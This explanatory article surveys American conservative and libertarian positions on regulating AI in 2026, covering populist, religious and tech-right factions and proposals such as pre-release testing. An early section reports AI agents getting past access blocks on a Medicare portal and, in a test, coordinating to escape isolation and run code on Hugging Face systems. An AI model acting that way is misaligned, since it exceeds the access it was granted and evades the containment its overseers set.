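# Conservative and libertarian positions on government responses to AI risk

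## The American right and the choices before government

Conservatives and libertarians in the United States disagree over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, whom it endangers, and which arm of government, if any, should act. In 2026 the governing Republican Party was itself divided on these questions. Donald Trump was president, J.D. Vance was vice president, and Republicans held both the House of Representatives and the Senate. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Republicans in Congress concentrated on supporting innovation rather than on safeguards. Democrats won the November midterm elections and will take over both chambers in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, however, and nearly any bill will still need his support, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The right's views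 on AI will therefore continue to shape what can become law.

### Frontier models and the incidents of 2026

Much of the argument is about frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, images and computer code, using thousands of specialized chips, rather than writing out the rules by which they work. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a child or search software for flaws, and its developers cannot list beforehand everything it will be able to do. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models therefore often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than ability.

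A company can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser, and have it work through a multi-step task without a person approving each step. The industry calls the result an agent. In 2026 several agents got into computer systems that their makers had no permission to enter.

On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. According to OpenAI's account in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence that it accessed patient records. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public and said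 that, as far as anyone yet knew, the agent had reached no personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The July incident was larger. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents turned one of OpenAI's internal software registries into a message board, coordinated there, looked for ways to escape the isolation OpenAI had imposed, and finally ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets. No human operator had ordered an attack. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached another company during a test, after an outside testing firm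 mistakenly gave the model internet access.

Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to badly configured tests, as Tom's Guide notes, whereas OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. Better procedure should prevent many incidents of the first kind, but OpenAI's case raises a harder question about how the models behave. The harm so far has been modest (Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare breach relatively minor), and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks controlling such agents is probably "as simple as engineering", as quoted in Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. Others were alarmed that the agents kept going after meeting a refusal.

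By mid-September, Congress was under pressure to respond to a run of grim warnings from industry leaders. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, told AI companies they could slow down voluntarily but rejected a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China". Trump called the safety fears a "hoax" and accused advocates of a slowdown of a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). But his former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, was demanding a pause alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders.

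### What people mean by "AI risk"

People use the phrase for at least five harms, and a good part of the quarrel comes from speakers having different ones in mind.

Catastrophic misuse means that a person uses AI to kill or injure on a large scale. The danger comes from the user, since the AI does what it is asked. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a scenario in which a lone psychopath builds a weapon of mass destruction in his garage.

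Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and, in the extreme case, that they can no longer stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that building AI more capable than people is comparable to Russian roulette. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, an estimate that covers more than loss of control. These are expert judgments, and nobody can measure the odds. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence for the mild form, in which agents overstep limits while pursuing an assigned task. People dispute whether the extreme form follows from the mild one.

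The evidence on job loss is mixed. Bannon argued in January 2026 that AI was already shutting people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, also discussed Joe Allen, another fierce critic of AI, who thought that it could not yet take Americans' jobs but might as it improved. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, point to research in which AI reduces demand for particular tasks, while its adoption can raise productivity and the demand for labor.

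Concern about harm to children doesn't depend on forecasts about future models, because chatbots are already in use. Several families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that a chatbot contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Courts have to decide in each case whether it did.

Concentrated power is the most ambiguous of the five, because the right fears two different holders of it. Bannon uses the word "technofeudalism" for the subjection of ordinary Americans to wealthy technology interests. Others worry first about the state. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* recounts that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, warned of a "surveillance state" when he banned Flock license-plate cameras from state highways in August. People who fear the companies may want a strong regulator to stand up to them, while people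 who fear the state see that regulator as part of the danger.

A policy that addresses one of these harms may not address the others. For example, an age limit on chatbots won't stop terrorists, and testing whether a model can help design a pathogen won't protect clerks from losing their jobs.

### The instruments

Governments have a fairly short list of things they can do, and most proposals combine several of them.

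- Doing nothing new leaves AI to the laws that already cover fraud, civil rights, cybersecurity and the like. Huddleston and DeHaven would have policymakers begin by asking what existing law covers.
- Transparency duties oblige developers to disclose how they assess the dangers of their models and to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
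- Liability makes a company pay, or face prosecution, when its product does harm. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the GUARD Act, would apply criminal liability to makers of sexually explicit chatbots.
- Audits bring in examiners to check whether a company's safety practices are what it claims. The accord that Trump signed with technology executives in September relies on voluntary ones, both internal and external.
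- Pre-release approval forbids a company to release a model until a public authority has tested or cleared it. More than 60 Trump allies asked the president for such a rule in May, in a letter that SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* attributes to the conservative group Humans First.
- A moratorium stops an activity for a time or for good. Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, while New York's one-year pause, which Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes, applies to data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.
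- Export controls limit the sale abroad of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing power. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

Export controls, unlike the other measures, target a foreign rival. They impose no safety requirements on American developers, so a politician can consistently favor strict controls on chips and no new safety rules at home. Domestic measures also raise the questions of whether the federal government or the states should adopt them, and whether federal law should displace state law, known as preemption.

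### Three camps, and where the division fails

The American Conservative divides the right into three groups on AI. One group, the skeptics, comes mostly from the religious and populist right. They worry about displaced workers, an economy arranged around a few technology companies, and the effects on families and local communities. They favor constraints such as limits on minors' access to chatbots or on data center construction. Hawley, DeSantis, and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah are in this group.

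The techno-optimists want AI built and deployed as fast as possible, both for its benefits and because they think the United States could lose a race with China. They support preemption, heavy investment and very light regulation. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, and the investor Marc Andreessen both belong to this camp. The magazine counts it as the smallest camp but the one in command inside the administration. Leicht's explanation, in *the devil you know*, is that the tech right does best on issues that get little public attention because it brings Republicans hardly any voters, while the Christian right and the jobs populists bring voters in states the party needs. If he is right, the attention AI drew in 2026 threatened the tech right's position.

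The largest group is a pro-business middle between these two, which includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. Its members dislike regulation and usually side with the techno-optimists, but many of them know little about AI policy and are not firmly committed to their views. They will make small concessions, such as requiring data center operators to pay extra for electricity, but would stop short of the tougher limits on data centers that skeptics want.

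Politicians in the middle can change position quickly. The magazine placed Senator Ted Cruz of Texas there, as someone making a real attempt to balance competing interests. Cruz had earlier backed a federal ban on state AI regulation, but in September he told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation". He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have seen a chance to compete with Vance for the 2028 presidential nomination. The American Conservative focuses on the second possibility.

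Some people and organizations don't fit the scheme well. The magazine names Dean Ball, a former Trump official now at OpenAI, as probably the most eloquent of the techno-optimists, but in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* Ball describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. The Alliance for a Better Future is even harder to place. The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers on the skeptics' side, but Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calls it a pro-AI group and lists it as an ally of the tech right's main political fund.

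### Populists and social conservatives, libertarians and the tech right

Three camps are enough for counting votes in Congress but too few for following the arguments, because two of them contain people who want different things for different reasons.

The skeptics include both populists and social conservatives. Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that populists want to protect blue-collar jobs and rebuild manufacturing, while social conservatives treat human dignity as the principle on which everything else rests, including economic freedom. If the government gave every citizen a share in the profits of AI and found work for everyone it displaced, much of the populist complaint would lose its force, but a parent who objects to a machine acting as a child's confidant would be no happier. Daniel Cochrane, then at the Heritage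 Foundation, a conservative think tank, traced the disagreement to what it means for a human being to flourish, which no transfer of income can settle. The two groups cooperate, and Hawley speaks for both, but an offer that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

Libertarians and the tech right are easier to confuse, since both resist new rules on AI developers. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* groups them as "technofuturist-libertarians" and sets them against Trump's nationalist base. The two groups differ over what the state may do on the industry's behalf. In June Trump floated a federal "partnership" with the major AI companies that would give the public part ownership of them. His administration had by then taken stakes in more than 20 companies in various industries. Huddleston and DeHaven object that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value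 of the government's own shares, and that a purchasing office may favor a company the government partly owns. Techno-optimists are split on such stakes, so the issue does not divide the two groups cleanly.

The difference is clearer on industrial policy and trade. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank broadly optimistic about AI, and three other organizations proposed that the federal government invest directly in strategic industries under a National Investment Council. *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook Isn’t Conservative*, a free-market critique in The Daily Economy, describes this as central planning. The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade* contrasts the tech right's "muscular nationalism" with the Cato Institute's support for peaceful international trade. Surveillance also divides libertarians from the tech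 right. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, has been seeking libertarian Republicans' votes to stop data brokers from collecting Americans' personal information through legal loopholes.

China hawks, whose priority is weakening or containing China, do not all fall on one side of these disagreements. Many of them are friendly to AI and want American companies to lead in it. Yet the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks with that outlook, oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while Sacks and Huang, who are as committed to AI as anyone on the right, support the sales.

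## The populist case for controlling AI

Populist conservatives worry mainly about corporate power. They expect a few AI companies to soon hold more wealth and influence than any private organization in American history, and they expect workers to suffer as factory towns did under free trade. They also say that AI developers admit they don't fully understand or control what they are making, and that nobody asked the public whether it wanted the technology. They conclude that elected government has to restrain the companies.

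Steve Bannon, who hosts the daily *War Room* program, and Senator Josh Hawley have made this argument at the greatest length. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, joined them in a 2025 fight over state AI laws. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who chairs the group Humans First, and Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, have helped turn the argument into a campaign.

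### Technofeudalism

Three days before Trump's second inauguration, Bannon explained what he means by "technofeudalism" in an interview with Inskeep (2025), *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*. He was quarrelling with Elon Musk over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners and which Bannon considers unfair to American-born workers. But he called the disagreement a "fundamental chasm", saying that the "oligarchs" of Silicon Valley "don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance". AI did not come up in the published interview, but it later became the most important example of his complaint.

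The left-wing economist Yanis Varoufakis gives the word "technofeudalism" a more exact meaning. His 2023 book *Technofeudalism* argues that digital platforms have pushed markets and profits out of the center of the economy. Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* explains that, in this theory, the platforms are fiefdoms that collect rent rather than profit because their users produce valuable information for free. Bannon's complaint is about who rules rather than where the money comes from, so it would stand even if economists showed that the platforms earn ordinary profits.

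In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, Hawley said that for twenty years each new product from the technology industry had moved power "from us to them". Smartphones addicted children, he said, while social media companies recorded every click and sold people's attention, and they "decide who can speak and who not". He believes AI strengthens people who are already the most powerful in the world.

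Bannon's remedy is to break the companies up. In October 2025 he told Becker, in *Steve Bannon*, that his movement is "neo-Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who regarded great private economic power as a danger to democracy. Bannon said American elites had copied the Chinese Communist Party's model of joining private power to state power. Becker objected that a few technology stocks hold up the market in which ordinary voters keep their retirement savings. Bannon answered that new competitors would create more value than the break-up destroyed, and that some of these share prices were "AI fantasy" anyway. The first answer is a guess, and the second is hard to reconcile with his warning, in the same conversation, that three or four companies are heading without controls toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental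 work. Investors can overpay for a dangerous technology, but if Bannon is right about the bubble, its collapse would also take away much of the money funding the AI race.

The best evidence that these companies hold unusual power is their political spending. Transformer reported that technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two new super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money for campaigns. According to SAN, Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC, spent roughly $8 million against Alex Bores in a Democratic congressional primary. Bores, a New York legislator who had championed state AI rules, lost. But the industry failed to get the ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation it wanted in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from Trump's budget bill.

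### Jobs and the lesson of globalization

Hawley expects drivers to lose their jobs first. He told the conference that self-driving vehicles would almost immediately eliminate the jobs of all the country's 3.5 million truckers and of about twice as many people who drive for services such as Uber. Manufacturing would follow, then fast food, banking and customer service. He also cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

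Hawley sees the lost wage as only part of the harm. He told the political magazine Compact in February 2026 that a republic needs independent citizens, and that people who cannot find productive work lose their independence. He therefore rejects universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. His 2026 First Things essay *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, which he also gave as a keynote for the think tank American Compass, describes a K-shaped economy in which engineers and investors rise while truck drivers, paralegals and recent graduates fall. He argues that sending the second group a monthly check would degrade them. This rules out a standard economic answer to disruption, which is that the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

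Much of the populist case draws on the memory of globalization. The American Conservative notes that the loss of American industry from the 1980s to the 2000s looms large for AI skeptics. Bannon told Becker that at Harvard Business School in the mid-1980s, nobody questioned globalization or maximizing shareholder value. In his telling, investors did fine under the trade deals that followed, but the deals crushed working-class Americans, whose taxes paid for the military that protected the trading system and whose children served in that military.

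The comparison with deindustrialization is strongest as a warning about politics. Experts can be right that a change will make the country richer, while the people it hurts go without help for decades. The comparison is weaker as an account of what AI will do to jobs. When a factory moves abroad, a tariff may bring some of the work back, but when software takes over a paralegal's tasks, there are no imports to tax. The people harmed may also differ, since Bannon and Hawley both fear for young office workers, who were not the main victims of deindustrialization.

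Another difference is that the factories have closed, whereas most of the job losses from AI are still forecasts. Hawley's own evidence shows this. He cites a report that nearly one in five American workers think AI or automation is likely to replace them, but that measures fear. He also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, but AI can change a job without abolishing it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which he also quotes, wrote only that "we may be witnessing" the early stages of displacement.

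Hawley replies that waiting for proof was a mistake in earlier industrial transitions, when reform often came only after decades of suffering. This time, he writes, the country can act before the damage is done. That is a good argument for preparing, but a weaker one for closing whole occupations to machines before anyone knows how many jobs are at stake.

### What would happen to the workers

The American Conservative finds the skeptics' proposals vague, especially on labor, which raises uncomfortable questions for Republicans. Hawley is more specific than most. In his 2025 speech he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents. His later essay adds dispensing medication, giving personal counsel and arguing in court. Under his proposals, companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker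 with a machine, and workers would gain rights over the use of AI where they work.

This list would protect truckers, pharmacists and trial lawyers, but it offers much less to customer-service agents and junior programmers. Hawley also wants to guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation, but he doesn't say who would have to provide the job if no employer did. If driverless trucks turn out cheaper, keeping them off the road will raise prices for everyone who buys goods shipped by truck. Hawley would accept that cost. He calls his approach putting people ahead of money, and he compares it to the eight-hour day, which mill owners also opposed on economic grounds.

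Collective bargaining may be a better answer than a list of occupations reserved for humans. In June 2026 Hawley spoke to the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that his Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out contract talks, had passed the House the week before. Unions could then negotiate over automation one workplace at a time, and Congress would not have to decide which jobs machines may do, but workers without a union would not benefit.

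Restricting immigration is the other populist remedy. Bannon wants an end to H-1B visas, and in October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that includes visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Fewer visas might leave more engineering jobs for Americans, but would not stop employers from automating those jobs.

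### What the builders admit

Few people dispute that developers only partly understand their own models. Researchers call the systems a "black box", and by September 2026 leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown to keep the technology under human control. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the Alliance for a Better Future, told The American Conservative that even the builders "can't tell us where this is going". Populists conclude that these companies should not decide alone what to release.

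Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and critic of the AI industry, told Transformer that the industry began talking about doom because anyone who needs to raise trillions of dollars has to make the product look revolutionary. He sees no way for a statistical process applied to stored data to threaten human existence, except by putting so many people out of work that they revolt. If he is right, populists who quote the executives' warnings are repeating claims made to attract investors.

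Populists can fairly reply that McNamee's explanation gives nobody a reason to trust the companies, and that since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the case for controlling AI has not depended on what executives say.

### Whether anyone consented

Technology companies know almost everything about their users and profit from it "entirely without your consent", Hawley said in 2025, and AI developers have trained their models on vast numbers of copyrighted works. He would give people property rights in certain kinds of data and let them sue. He would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

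Hawley's best example, which he describes in First Things, is a $6 billion data center that a developer wanted to build in Festus, Missouri, a river town of 12,000 people. Hundreds of residents packed a high school gymnasium, and nearly forty of them questioned the city council about power, water and the town's future. The council approved the project, and a week later voters threw out every incumbent who was up for re-election. Hawley presents this as proof that Americans still make this choice for themselves. It is good evidence that officials had misjudged what the town would accept, but it also counts against the broader claim that citizens have no say, because residents were able to vote the incumbents out.

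The same difficulty arises nationally. Americans elected the government that promotes AI, and they can elect another. Populists can reply by pointing to how Congress handled the ban on state AI laws. Its sponsors put it into an enormous budget bill with so little notice that Greene voted for the bill without knowing the ban was there. She then called it a violation of state rights and said she would have voted no. If a member of Congress didn't know about the ban, her constituents can hardly have agreed to it. Still, once people objected, elected senators voted almost unanimously to remove the ban.

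### From censorship and jobs to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk was a late addition to the populist case. Bannon's interview in January 2025 was about oligarchs and visas. When Hawley called that September for the government to inspect all frontier systems, his stated reason was to find out what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy", and he didn't mention engineered diseases or AI escaping control. In February 2026 he still told Compact that others knew far more than he did about the technical and national security risks, and he named job loss as his own top concern. He has since sponsored bills on model evaluation, liability for AI agents, and a moratorium on data centers.

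In October 2025, Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The signatories would lift the prohibition only after a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and after "strong public buy-in". Scientists could settle the first condition, but the second applies the populist demand for consent to the most extreme form of AI.

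This made it easy for populists to adopt the concern about catastrophic risk. They already believed that unaccountable executives were experimenting on the public, and now the experiment could do more harm, with the same people to blame. The concern also helped their case with other Republicans, because a party wary of regulating employers is more willing to regulate a threat to national security.

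AI safety campaign groups also helped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has pressed for AI regulation for years, organized the superintelligence statement. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI deals with both the harms chatbots already cause and long-term threats to humanity, so it can speak to parents as well as people worried about extinction. By the spring of 2026, these groups and Bannon's allies were ready to sign the same document.

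### The Humans First letter

More than 60 people signed the letter that Humans First sent to Trump in mid-May 2026, and Bannon and Kremer were the best known. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Steinhauser, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* adds Ryan Girdusky, who founded the 1776 Project PAC. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen signatories were church leaders, so they may well have been a majority, although most headlines were about Bannon.

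The signatories warned that frontier models could damage cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and national defense, Gizmodo reported. They wrote that the most powerful systems could already help design bioweapons or soon would be able to. They wanted government to treat such systems as seriously as it treats nuclear materials and aircraft. They also saw a danger in models that companies use internally and never release.

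The signatories' other reasons concerned authority. They wrote that the companies operate with little accountability, and the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes them as saying that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". They did not think any private corporation should decide alone whether to deploy technology that could affect the nation's security. They told the president that America did not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. They included workers and children among those at risk, but their main argument does not depend on concern for either group.

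The letter's signatories asked Trump for an executive order that would require testing, evaluation, vetting and government approval of "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before deployment. The Daily Beast described this as approval for all AI models, which is much broader than the letter's wording. Companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews. The letter's proposal would make such reviews compulsory and allow the government to block deployment.

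Trump did not give them that power. When the letter appeared, the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a bipartisan group that wants AI safeguards, was still asking him to publish the framework. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the order. The signatories got a form of federal review, but not the compulsion or veto they had asked for.

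The campaign continued after the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Steinhauser joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in a letter asking for an investigation and for rules on testing and releasing dangerous models, so that the government would act "before a warning shot becomes a preventable disaster". Gold (2026) reports that by September the administration was running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruists try to do the most good through careful calculation, and many work on AI risk, but the label is a poor fit for Bannon or three dozen church leaders.

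### Giving the power to Washington

Populists who object to concentrated power seem to be asking for more of it in the presidency. A president who could approve or block every frontier model would have great leverage over the companies that make them, and could use it to protect the public or to reward his friends.

The objection is especially strong against Bannon and Hawley. Bannon told Inskeep that he had wanted for a decade to dismantle the administrative state (the permanent federal agencies and their rules), and he praised Musk's plans to cut it. But mandatory testing would need an agency, or something very like one. Hawley writes that "a country governed by experts is not self-governing", and he compares Silicon Valley's claim to manage AI with the old Progressive belief in rule by specialists. But inspecting a frontier model requires specialists, wherever they work.

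Events in 2026 gave some support to this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration spent two months that summer restricting some frontier models and allowing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split the release into restricted tiers after officials reviewed what the model could do. The government was already deciding who could use which model, and outsiders could not easily check its reasons.

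Populists reply that somebody will hold this power anyway, and that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Bannon adds that the state and the industry have already joined forces, so leaving the companies alone would preserve that alliance. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the market is a neutral alternative, but it is a weaker defense of the letter's proposal, an approval system that depends on an executive order. Bannon himself says that technology executives are "inside the wire" at the White House. If he is right, the proposal would put the decision where he thinks their influence is greatest. A statute with published standards and judicial review would fit his diagnosis better.

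Some of Hawley's other proposals don't have this problem. Rights over personal data and the freedom to sue would give power to individuals and courts, union contracts would give it to workers, and leaving state laws alone would give it to fifty legislatures. But none of these would reliably stop a dangerous model before its release, which was the subject of the letter. Populists want both to spread power out and to have someone able to stop a catastrophe, and it is hard to fully achieve both.

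### Bannon and Sanders

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington organized by the Future of Life Institute. Both blamed company executives. Sanders told nearly 300 people that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", and that executives chasing profit were making the decisions. Bannon said the executives had money and power but not the public's trust. "We're not doomers," he added, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), but he would not let the companies do whatever they wanted.

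Sanders and Bannon disagree about what to do, most clearly over China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send home Chinese nationals in American laboratories. Sanders regards superintelligence as a danger to people everywhere, so he needs China's cooperation. Bannon is defending American citizens against both their own elites and a foreign rival. A pause treaty would require some of the exchanges of knowledge that he wants to cut off, since each country would have to verify that the other had stopped.

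The two sides also disagree about how to use state power. Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill to ban superintelligence, wants Congress to pass laws limiting concentrated power and to fund regulators to enforce them. He would also abolish super PACs and bar companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages. SAN observes that Bannon prefers to work through a president who uses his power directly against the industry. Bannon's approach therefore depends heavily on who is in office, while Casar's would bind any president.

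Hawley is closer to the left on labor, but for different reasons. He defends unions and distrusts corporate donors because he thinks that God made people for work and that a man without it cannot support a family or live as a free citizen. He also blames the "progressive cultural elite," among others, for shutting working families out of decisions. An agreement with Democrats on union contracts would therefore leave most of their other disagreements unresolved.

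In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) came away from the assembly unsure how so much shared anger would lead to concrete action. So far the alliance has worked best at blocking policies. Sanders and Bannon both opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, which required them to agree only that the ban was a bad idea. A federal testing law would be harder, because they would also have to agree on who runs the tests, what happens to a model that fails, and whether to talk to China about it.

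## The religious and family case for limits on AI

Social conservatives often support the same bills as populists, but they start from the belief that people have a given nature. In their view, that nature includes having a body, depending on others, growing up in a family and being responsible for one's actions. They judge a technology by whether it helps people live according to that nature, whoever owns it.

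A social conservative would object to an AI girlfriend for lonely teenage boys because it teaches them to give their affection to something that cannot return it. The objection would stand even if a charity built the product, gave it away, published the code and won a local referendum on the project, which would resolve most of the populist complaint about profit, secrecy and consent. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, told Point of View that such products are an attack on "what it means to be human beings". He wants AI developers to leave people's social nature alone.

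The argument rests on a premise that many Americans reject, and it applies to adults as well as children. If simulated love degrades a teenager, it presumably degrades a lonely widower too. Some legislators accept that consequence. One in Ohio has proposed a ban on marrying AI systems, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Most family groups have concentrated on protecting children, where they can win support from people who don't share their view of human nature, because the law already protects children from some of their own choices.

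### Magnifica humanitas

Pope Leo XIV made the most prominent religious version of the argument in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal teaching letter presented on May 25, 2026. He had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conflict between labor and capital.

Leo XIV writes that the technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil". Richards (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*. But Leo adds that technology "is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a neutral tool will want to punish only those who misuse it, while someone who agrees with Leo can also question how a company designed it and what its investors wanted. Leo includes regulators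 among the people who shape technology, so he gives no reason to assume that their influence will be good.

The letter opens with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who try to build a tower to heaven. First Things' *A Boomer, But An Augustinian* reads the tower as an image of a technological age in which people want to surpass human nature, and finds the opposite view in the encyclical, that limits are part of human dignity. Leo also reviews earlier Catholic social teaching and repeats Paul VI's 1970 warning that scientific and economic progress without moral progress will eventually turn against humanity. Catholic specialists interviewed for the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* praised his use of solidarity, the common good and subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one, such as a family or a town, can do for itself.

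American conservatives disagreed about the letter. Richards called it perfectly timed. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* was more reserved, though its reviewer welcomed the heavy use of John Paul II. The harshest criticism from the skeptical side came in Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI*, which faults Leo for treating technological development as the natural course of events and for offering few specifics. The second complaint is hard to answer from the passages his admirers quote, because they supply standards for judging a policy but a legislator couldn't derive an age limit or a testing rule from them.

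The administration was divided too. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* recalls that Vice President Vance, a Catholic, had said in May 2025 that the US government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was. *‘The Grand Humbling’*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, reports that Vance praised the encyclical while David Sacks, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Dean Ball attacked it. The Examiner column argues that the pope and the populist right share a framework. They share some targets, but Leo is writing for all of humanity, and an "America First" policy has to rank Americans above others.

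### The family-policy groups

The Institute for Family Studies was trying to turn such principles into federal policy more than a year before the encyclical. In *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Hayden (2025) made five recommendations to the White House as it prepared its AI Action Plan. They praised Trump for naming human flourishing among his goals for AI, ahead of competitiveness and national security. They also warned that preserving what is distinctly human is especially hard when the state sponsors the technological change.

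The Institute for Family Studies' later publications are more combative. *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* bases its case against AI companies on their own conduct, citing a Reuters investigation of internal Meta rules that had allowed the company's AI to act romantically with minors, and the flirtatious anime companion that Elon Musk's company added to its chatbot Grok. *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, a letter to Trump, opposes federal preemption of state protections for children until Congress acts.

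In March 2026, the institute joined other family and religious organizations in the Alliance for a Better Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) lists the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the alliance's members. The group planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said it would fight companies that were spending millions to win "regulatory and legal amnesty" and eliminate state protections.

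The Alliance for Better Future calls itself "pro-innovation" as well as pro-family, which helps explain why observers have placed it on both sides of the AI debate. Its launch statement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, quotes its chairman, Tim Estes, saying that the country cannot beat China "by copying China’s values". Estes wants America to win the race with AI that defends human dignity and freedom. He doesn't explain what the country should do if a safeguard causes it to lose its lead, which is when the two goals conflict.

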